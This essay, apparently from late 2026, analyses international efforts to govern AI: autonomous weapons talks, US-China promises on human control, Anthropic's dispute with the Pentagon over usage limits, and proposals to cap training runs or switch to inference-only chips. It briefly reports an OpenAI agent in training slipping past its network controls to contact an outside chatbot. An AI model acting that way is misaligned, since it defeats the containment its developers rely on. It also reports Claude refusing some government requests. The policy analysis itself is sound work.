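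The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and then recommend whether it should be binding. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. But some delegations would not even accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A state that fields an autonomous weapon in late 2026 therefore breaks no treaty rule written for such weapons.

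Governments have also made voluntary declarations outside the UN. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They promise, among other things, to review the legality of new systems, to train the people who use them, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost the support of the strongest states. The United States and China both refused to sign in February 2026 (Pearson, *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*). Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* gives the figures for the later summits.

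| Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit in The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states | Led it | Did not endorse |
| Summit in Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 states | Endorsed | Declined |
| Summit in Spain, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states | Declined | Declined |
| UN committee vote, October 2026 | 163 states | Voted against | Abstained |
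| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | Consensus | Accepted | Accepted |

The only text of 2026 in the table that both governments accepted commits them to nothing except more talks.

### Two understandings between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made narrower promises to each other. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting.

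A year later the UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. These governments could oppose the resolution without wanting a machine to start a nuclear war, because it covered the systems that carry warnings and orders as well as the decision to launch. But their votes suggest they prefer a promise in their own words to one that other states can interpret.

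The two sides have described the Trump-Xi understanding of November 2026 differently. Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made by AI and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

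Bessent described an agreement, while Xinhua reported a proposal by Xi. The words quoted from Xinhua don't mention military decisions and could equally refer to AI that escapes its makers' control. If the United States accused China of a breach, Chinese officials could reply that they had never announced such a promise.

Bessent's own account is also ambiguous. He spoke first of any military decision and then of major military actions, and TechRadar notes that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major. If a human has to be involved only in major actions, a general could approve an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose whom to kill.

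### What armies already do

The best-known report of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces allied to the Tripoli government had hunted retreating opponents in 2020 with drones and other weapons. These included the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which the panel said could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or killed anyone that way. In Ukraine, both sides have drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target an operator has picked, so jamming no longer stops them. A Ukrainian developer said in 2023 that its drones had also struck targets on their own, on a small scale.

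According to WAMC, campaigners say armies have used drones that strike independently in only a few instances. Anews notes that public information often doesn't show how far a human was involved in a particular attack, so it is hard to be more definite. No state is publicly known to have been penalized for using an autonomous weapon. In the Libyan case, Turkey had also broken a UN arms embargo, a much clearer rule, and the Security Council did not sanction it for that either.

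Software that recommends targets to people is much more widely used. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israeli officers had used a system called Lavender to list tens of thousands of suspected militants in Gaza, and often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

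On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a primary school in Minab. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, cites a Military Times investigation that attributed the strike to old data in Maven, an American targeting system that still listed the school as a military compound. If that is right, the people in charge relied on wrong information from Maven, and a rule requiring human involvement would not have prevented the strike.

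### Anthropic's refusal

As a supplier, Anthropic tried to enforce a limit on autonomous weapons through its contract terms, which barred the US Department of Defense from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic refused, arguing that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person.

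The department's case was about reliability too. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), officials said commanders couldn't be sure a model with built-in restrictions would perform a lawful task when they needed it. The officials didn't accuse Anthropic of secretly tampering with Claude. The court record also describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments and classified documents.

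On 27 February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave itself six months to remove Claude. OpenAI signed a replacement deal the same day and said it would provide its models only through the cloud, so that nobody could build them directly into weapons. Hours after the designation, American forces were still using Claude to assess intelligence and plan strikes in Iran, according to press reports cited by Hiebert. Neither of Anthropic's two limits covered planning for human commanders.

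Anthropic sued in two courts, which considered different laws and reached different results.

| | San Francisco, August 2026 | Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| **Who can be a risk** | An adversary that may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate how a system works |
| **Decision** | Judge Rita Lin found the designation unlawful | A 2-1 majority of the appeals court upheld the exclusion |
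| **Effect** | The ruling still stood in late September | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, accepted that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse authorised work. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Other federal agencies may still use Claude under this ruling.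 Anthropic said in September that it was considering its options, including further review.

Judge Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government. The appeals court rejected the company's retaliation claim and attributed the exclusion to the contract dispute. On either account, the company lost business because it refused to drop its limits. The appeals ruling also makes it risky for other suppliers to build limits into their models. Such limits are harder for an army to ignore than a contract clause, and the majority treated this as a reason to exclude the supplier.

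Anthropic's refusal could not keep AI from the Pentagon while other developers were ready to sell. If an army can choose among four capable developers and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The chances aren't independent in practice, since a developer that sees a rival lose a contract for refusing has more reason to accept. A government could solve this by putting the same limit in every contract, but here the government was the customer, and it objected to the limit.

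### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the September meeting that the law of war already applies in full to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing case for new bans and wanted each state to decide how to keep control. It also claimed that such weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war. India supported further talks but warned against stigmatising new technology. The United States asked for more work on how existing rules apply and for voluntary exchanges about national practice.

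This position has some merit. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians whatever weapon the attacker uses, and courts have decades of experience in applying it. Part of the experts' work also restates that law. One paragraph of the draft covers weapons whose effects a commander can't anticipate and limit, and the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes the law of war, connected it with the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

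The case for new rules is strongest where existing law has gaps or is unclear. No treaty plainly forbids accurate autonomous weapons that target enemy soldiers, which many campaigners object to most. War crimes trials also depend heavily on what the accused knew and intended, but the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike or when. Austria said that without common rules, every state would interpret the law in its own way.

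The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, not a truck or bridge that becomes a target only because of how the enemy uses it. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Existing law is enough to condemn a massacre, but it gives outsiders little basis for objecting when an army stops requiring human approval for attacks and kills only soldiers. New rules would provide that basis, but they would not make anyone more willing to punish the United States or Russia. The three kinds of conduct covered by the current promises also differ a good deal in how much punishment they would need.

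### Nuclear launch

Outsiders would have almost no chance of detecting a breach of the nuclear promise, because the software is in some of a state's most secret buildings and the first visible sign of automation might be a launch.

A breach has little appeal, because a leader who let software decide would give up his most important power and gain very little in return. In the earlier weapons game, the payoff might be 2.5 for a lone breach and 3 for keeping the promise, so even an impatient government would keep it. The exception is a state that fears a first strike could kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, and by most accounts it still left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

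A breach would be hard to punish. Rivals that learned of one could publish what they knew, but automating their own forces in return would increase the danger to everyone. Few governments would risk confronting a state whose nuclear forces might launch automatically.

Error is the larger worry. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported several incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would almost certainly have begun with more missiles and ground radar had not confirmed these. He could reject the satellite warning because he had something to check it against. A president whose satellites, radars and intelligence summaries all depended on similar AI would still control the decision, but would be much less likely to spot a mistake.

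The nuclear promise will probably hold because leaders want to keep this power for themselves, even though no one can enforce it. The two governments could make it more useful by also promising never to base a launch decision on a single automated warning. Both would have good reason to keep that promise, even though neither could verify that the other was keeping it.

### Weapons that target people

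A norm against machines that choose human targets has much less support from self-interest. Autonomous drones resist jamming and need fewer operators.

Suppose this raises the payoff from a lone breach from 5 to 9, while the payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual breach stay at 3 and 1. The lowest discount factor that sustains restraint then rises from 0.5 to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75, or to 0.91 if others need three years to prove the breach. A government at war that sees a one in five chance each year of losing everything will often have a discount factor below 0.91. The calculation also assumes that both sides start by complying, but both sides in Ukraine already use drones with some of the necessary software.

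Since the difference may be only a software setting, a drone's wreckage would show its capabilities but not necessarily how it was used. The experts defined these weapons by capability, which helps because a rule against possessing the capability would require no proof of how an army had used it. But such a rule would also cover a great many ordinary drones, which is one reason to doubt that armies would accept it.

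The states most willing to condemn a breach have little power over the most likely violators. Two of the five governments that voted against negotiations in October have a veto in the Security Council. Other countries could refuse to buy a violator's weapons or supply it with parts. But the cameras and processors in a small drone are civilian goods that many companies sell, and a country under attack won't stop buying drones because their maker broke a norm. Prosecution is possible if the attack also broke the law of war, though usually only after the violator has lost power.

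Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states leave the consensus forum and write a treaty by majority vote, as an earlier coalition did for cluster munitions in the Oslo Process, which began in 2007. They count 111 signatories to the resulting convention and believe it has made using these weapons more damaging to a state's reputation. But the United States, Russia and China did not join, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. A treaty on autonomous weapons might do better in peacetime, by discouraging companies from developing antipersonnel versions and banks from financing them. States under threat could still leave it, as Russia's neighbours have left the landmine ban.

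Armed groups and criminals are a more promising target for enforcement. The UN human rights office has warned that they could obtain such weapons, and the great powers have good reason to prevent that. Even governments that want these weapons for themselves might agree to track sales, require a lock that disables stolen drones, and punish dealers who supply armed groups. The most powerful states would want others to obey these rules, although the rules would not protect soldiers from a rival army's drones.

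Accidents will be common if these weapons spread. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The two governments treated it as an accident, which was easy because they were allies. Rivals would want more than an apology. The duties suggested earlier for owners of runaway AI agents would also suit stray weapons.

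A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is therefore likely to fail between armies at war. Among states at peace, it could slow the spread of these weapons, and a narrower norm against supplying them to armed groups has a fair chance of holding.

### AI advice to human commanders

No existing promise clearly restricts AI that recommends a target for a person to approve. Lavender, as +972 described it, and Maven in the Minab strike would both satisfy a requirement that a human be involved. A requirement that the human actually judge the recommendation is harder to meet. Whether an officer can do so depends on how much time and information they have and how free they are to refuse.

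Outsiders can't see any of these, and the temptation to cut them is constant. An officer who approves 40 recommendations an hour has 90 seconds for each. At ten minutes each, the officer could approve only six an hour, and an army would need nearly seven officers to keep the same pace. A government whose enemy works faster will be reluctant to accept that, even if it values careful judgement.

Foreign governments would struggle to punish a lapse that leaves no trace outside the headquarters. The attacker's own commanders, legislature and courts can demand the records, so this is the only one of the three cases with a central enforcer, although it may not want to act. Suppliers also have some influence, but Anthropic's experience gives them reason to be wary of using it.

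For now, there is no norm on AI advice that other states could enforce against a great power. Governments that want one could begin with rules for their own forces that an investigator can check afterwards. An army could record how long an officer spent on each target and what the officer saw, and require a new check of any site whose data is older than a set limit. If Military Times was right about Minab, even a limit of a few years would have flagged the school, which had been in use for more than a decade.

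## A worked assessment: limits on dangerous training runs

No shared rule yet limits how large a training run a company or government may carry out. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for a way to slow down in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

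The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so. They did not ask anyone to stop training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies as increasingly agreeing that they need to slow down, but unable to do so alone.

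Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would take the same step, and that Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, posted "Dario is right". Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

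### Why a company's pause is not yet a norm

Some companies did stop work in 2026. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.

| Company | What it stopped | Did the pause end? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | The first stopped for two weeks. The second went ahead on 28 August |
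| Anthropic, summer | Its riskier reinforcement learning, and outside tests of hacking ability | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use of software tools | No end date, and no reported restart by early October |

OpenAI began the September pause after an agent in training got past its network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards. Similarly, an airline might ground its aircraft over a faulty part, but nobody expects other airlines to do the same unless they use that part. A norm would require OpenAI's rivals to believe they should stop too, even if nothing had gone wrong at their own companies.

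The best evidence of such a belief would be a company giving up a profitable run, without having had an accident, because it thought the run would break a shared rule. It would also be evidence if a company that went ahead with such a run felt it had to hide or excuse it, and if customers or partners then withheld something from the company. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is the closest example so far, but letting evaluators in is much easier than abandoning a model.

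On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described this as self-policing. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court, and its reported terms put no limit on training. The auditors could still be useful if a limit is agreed later, because a company that has already let outsiders in would find it easier to prove it was complying.

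### What Trump and Xi have said

The US government has already intervened in how American companies release their models. Fortune (2026) reports that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Officials controlled who could use the model but did not restrict the company from training a better one.

Trump has rejected limits on training. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and compared warnings about AI to what he calls hoaxes about climate change and Russia. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes his reason for not working with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he called AI "almost completely good" and opposed "anything to control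 or stifle" it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November.

Xi speaks more warmly about cooperation, but he has not publicly offered to limit Chinese training either. In July he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Sharing models openly would spread their benefits but make a limit harder to keep, because nobody can recall a published model. In November he called for keeping AI under human control, which is compatible with a training limit but doesn't imply one.

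Some American politicians want much more. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to a 22 November essay in which Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of the technology.

So there is no norm against dangerous training runs, though support for one is growing among the people who carry them out. Two detailed proposals describe what governments could adopt if they changed their minds.

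### A low ceiling on training

The first is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

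| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23, on a model that already exists | Forbidden |

The ceiling is 1/500 of the 5 × 10^26 limit used in earlier examples. DeepSeek's 2024 model V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, would have exceeded it. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and better methods will produce more capable models with the same computation. Their definitions also close two of the gaps described earlier by counting later fine-tuning as training and an operation on 8-bit numbers as a full operation.

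Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Members could trade chips with one another under supervision but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. Selling chipmaking machines, even between members, would need American and Chinese consent, since a country could otherwise join, build a chip industry and leave.

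The treaty would also ban some research, including work on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models.

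If one member suspected another of a breach, the response could escalate as follows:

1. The accused state acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. An executive council examines the case. It can order an inspection, require the state to give up chips, or call for sanctions.
3. Members restrict trade, freeze assets, ban travel and appeal to the UN Security Council.
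4. As a last resort, any member may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb them. It must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and the others promise not to retaliate if the action was justified.

A state could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face force if it then worked towards superintelligence. This is much stricter than the landmine treaty, which Poland left without losing its right to make mines.

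### Chips that only run finished models

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train advanced models and make inference-only chips instead. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a question, without changing its parameters. Training changes those parameters and needs thousands of chips that can communicate as one system, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains.

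An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that it could also block any model that hadn't passed safety tests. In the strictest version, the factory builds a single model's weights into the circuits, where the owner can't change them. If the model proved dangerous, the owner couldn't fix it with a software update and would have to switch the chip off.

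Model-specific chips already exist. According to AI Central, the company Taalas changes only two of a chip's roughly 100 metal layers for each new model, and claims it can begin shipping about two months after receiving the model. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), a paper by Chinese researchers, describes a similar design. Few customers want a chip that becomes outdated when the next model appears, but these chips would stay useful longer if nobody could train a next model.

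The changeover would have three stages. Governments would first find and register existing chips, mostly through sales, tax and shipping records. Those chips would then run only finished models, under supervision, while factories started making the new kind. Finally, owners would retire the old chips. Holliday suggests a pause of about ten years. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

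The middle stage is the most vulnerable because the old chips could still be used to train models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three ways to be confident that the chips are only running finished models. A verifier could account for more than 95 per cent of a site's computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs so thoroughly that almost no hidden data could leave. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

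*We need a hardware moratorium now* similarly argues for halting AI hardware, on the grounds that governments could verify a halt in chip production but not a limit on software or computation.

### Whether others would see a breach

Both plans rely on the size of the largest training runs. William Fithian, a statistician who co-wrote the hardwired pause, estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. He says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. If he is right, a secret Chinese project would need a large share of the country's chips to overtake the leading American models.

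Scher and colleagues admit that sites with fewer than 100 H100s may be hard to find, though their rules cover any with more than 16. Their treaty has two further weaknesses:

- It allows lighter inspection of military and intelligence data centres, which are where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden run.
- Its surprise inspections need the consent of every member of the executive council. The council starts with only the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own secret sites.

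The second weakness is also the Security Council's main fault. The drafters could fix it by letting either country demand an inspection of the other, with a yearly maximum to prevent harassment. They already limit inspections to 20 a year in each country.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. *The Closing Window* warns that this would change if a new manufacturing method made huge factories unnecessary. Neither plan removes the hidden chips that already exist, though those chips would age.

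### Better algorithms

Improvements in training methods threaten both plans. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take ten times as much computation as Astra, or about a million of the same chips for five months. The table shows how long it would be before 10,000 chips were enough to train it.

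| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11 years |
| 2 times | 7 years |
| 3 times | 4 years |

A ten-year pause would therefore require gains of less than about 1.6 times a year. Gains might slow that much, because researchers would no longer have large training runs to learn from, but nobody has tested this. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for about two years' worth of gains.

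This is why Scher and colleagues want to ban research as well as large runs. They dislike banning research but think a ban on training alone would buy too little time. A research ban is hard to enforce because a few people with ordinary computers can have an important idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a state could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then use the results in larger runs elsewhere. Inspectors might catch this at a declared site by comparing training code with a list of approved techniques, but they couldn't if the training was secret too.

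Existing models could also do the research. An inference-only chip would stop a model from training its successor on that chip, but not from suggesting better training methods to people who had hidden some old chips. The hardwired pause therefore needs either a research ban or close monitoring of approved models, either of which would be more intrusive than controls on factories.

### Whether a breach would pay

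In the earlier example, restraint was worth 30 and a breach was worth 14 + 91w, where w was the chance of gaining a decisive advantage. A breach was therefore worth more than restraint once w passed about 18 per cent. For a dangerous training run, w is the chance that the violator finishes the model before others stop it, multiplied by the chance that a finished model is decisive. If these are 40 and 50 per cent respectively, w is 20 per cent and a breach is worth about 32, slightly more than restraint. If a treaty halves the chance of finishing, w falls to 10 per cent, a breach is worth about 23, and restraint is better.

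| Term | Low ceiling on training | Inference-only chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decisive win (w) | Lower, because a violator has less of a lawful head start and others may use force | Little changed at first, then much lower until better algorithms raise it again |
| Yearly value of restraint (R) | Lower, because members give up new models and much research | Lower, but members can go on expanding their use of existing models |
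| Yearly income after a failed breach (P) | Lower, because of sanctions and the loss of chips | Lower if suppliers refuse further chips |
| Value of winning (V) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The low ceiling's largest effect is to shrink a violator's head start. In the earlier example, a developer that had lawfully completed four-fifths of a forbidden run needed only 20 more days to finish it. If it had to stop at 10^24 operations, it would need nearly all of the 100 days. But companies already have models trained far beyond that ceiling, and a violator could start from one of them. Scher and colleagues would also let members keep their chips, and they admit that this may leave too little time to stop a determined state. After a completed hardwired pause, a violator without a hidden stock of training chips would first have to make new ones, which could take years.

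Strict rules also make restraint less attractive. Suppose the research ban and other limits reduce the yearly value of restraint from 3 to 2.5. Restraint is then worth 25, and a breach becomes the better choice once w passes 12 per cent instead of 18. Penalties that left a violator with no income if its attempt failed would raise that threshold to 20 per cent. A treaty this strict must therefore be able to impose severe penalties to be about as stable as a milder treaty without them.

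None of this helps with a leader who expects to win and doubts the danger. Holliday and Fithian assume that both governments want to pause if each can check the other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will is missing but expect leaders to act once they understand the risk. Trump has heard the warnings and dismissed them. Holliday thinks AI-enabled attacks that crippled critical infrastructure could change politicians' minds quickly. That may be right, but an attack would make people fear hacking, and they might respond by tightening security instead of limiting training.

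### Who would punish, and what if it was a mistake?

The draft treaty gives every member permission to punish, but the two most powerful members must agree before the council can act. If China broke the limit, it could block a finding against itself, and the United States would have to decide alone whether to use sanctions or force, with the same danger of war as without a treaty. The promise not to retaliate against a justified attack would offer little protection, because the state under attack would deny that it was justified. The UN Charter also takes precedence over other treaties, and many lawyers would dispute that self-defence covers bombing a data centre before any attack has begun.

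A hardwired pause would give other countries a larger part in enforcement. The Netherlands and Germany could stop supplying lithography machines and mirrors to a violator without attacking anyone. Eichengreen and his co-authors note that shipping one of ASML's most advanced machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so a secret delivery would be difficult. They also want controls on rare earths, which would give China something to withhold if the United States broke the pause.

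The two plans also handle mistakes differently. Under the draft treaty, a government that discovers a forbidden run on its territory must report it and stop it, which allows for honest errors. But under the definitions, members are to assume that any unauthorised work beyond the limits aims at superintelligence. That could include a university that connected 20 chips and trained a slightly oversized model. It would be safer to presume bad intent only for large or concealed runs, and to treat small ones reported promptly as accidents.

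A hardwired pause should produce fewer accidental runs once the old chips are gone. An incomplete register is a more likely mistake. A company that finds forgotten chips in a warehouse needs to be able to declare them without a heavy penalty, or it will be tempted to leave them unregistered.

### Power over chips

Whoever decides which chips may run which models would have great power. The Mint article on the hardwired pause concedes that today's leading developers could become privileged monopolists, because no newcomer could train a rival model. It calls for regulation to prevent that. Governments could cap prices or require developers to license their models, but they would also gain influence over a technology that citizens use to get information. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic is a reason to worry about how a government might use its power of approval.

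Scher and colleagues accept that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that an unrestricted race is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument would persuade only someone who thinks that superintelligence is likely soon and that its makers could control it. Someone who doubts either would think that tracking is sure to reduce freedom, while the danger it protects against may never arise.

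The draft also concentrates power in two states. The United States and China could amend the treaty by agreeing with each other, and the change would bind every other member. Other governments might accept this to prevent a catastrophe, but they would have little reason to regard the rule as their own.

### Two countries or many

Scher and colleagues give rough estimates of how long restraint would last if other countries kept going.

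| Who holds back | Time before others catch up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | About six months | Chinese developers continue |
| The United States and China | Probably a couple of years | The next country takes the lead |
| Both, with nearly all other countries | As long as the coalition holds | More governments have to agree and comply |

Even six months may understate what the United States could do alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to copy or steal. It sets out four options that the US government could enforce under domestic law:

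- A temporary halt, with all computing reserved for customers.
- A requirement to spend, for example, 70 per cent of computing on customers and 25 per cent on safety research that the company publishes.
- A rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research.
- A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate.

The second option is clever, because a company has little reason to disguise work on better models as safety research if its rivals can read the results. The fourth depends on judgements that a company could lobby against and a hostile government could abuse. The AI Futures Project gives an example limit of a 1 per cent chance of permanent catastrophe per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the combined chance would reach about 40 per cent in 17 months.

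A pact between the United States and China could start sooner than a worldwide treaty and would cover most of the leading developers. Its weakness is that each country would be the only one able to punish the other. A wider coalition without them could restrict supplies, but Fithian thinks it could slow a superpower determined to continue, not stop it.

The best arrangement would be a pact between the two superpowers that also binds the main suppliers. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea could promise to stop supplying either party if a technical panel found a breach. Neither superpower should have a veto over the panel. Taiwan would have to take part too, but China would object to treating it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's nuclear commitments as a precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles,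 and it admits nuclear inspectors under a separate agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

They also describe a gradual route to their treaty, starting with joint declarations and confidence-building between Washington and Beijing. The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September could be the first stage. For the later stages, Trump would have to drop his opposition to any outside control of the technology, or a successor would have to take a different view.
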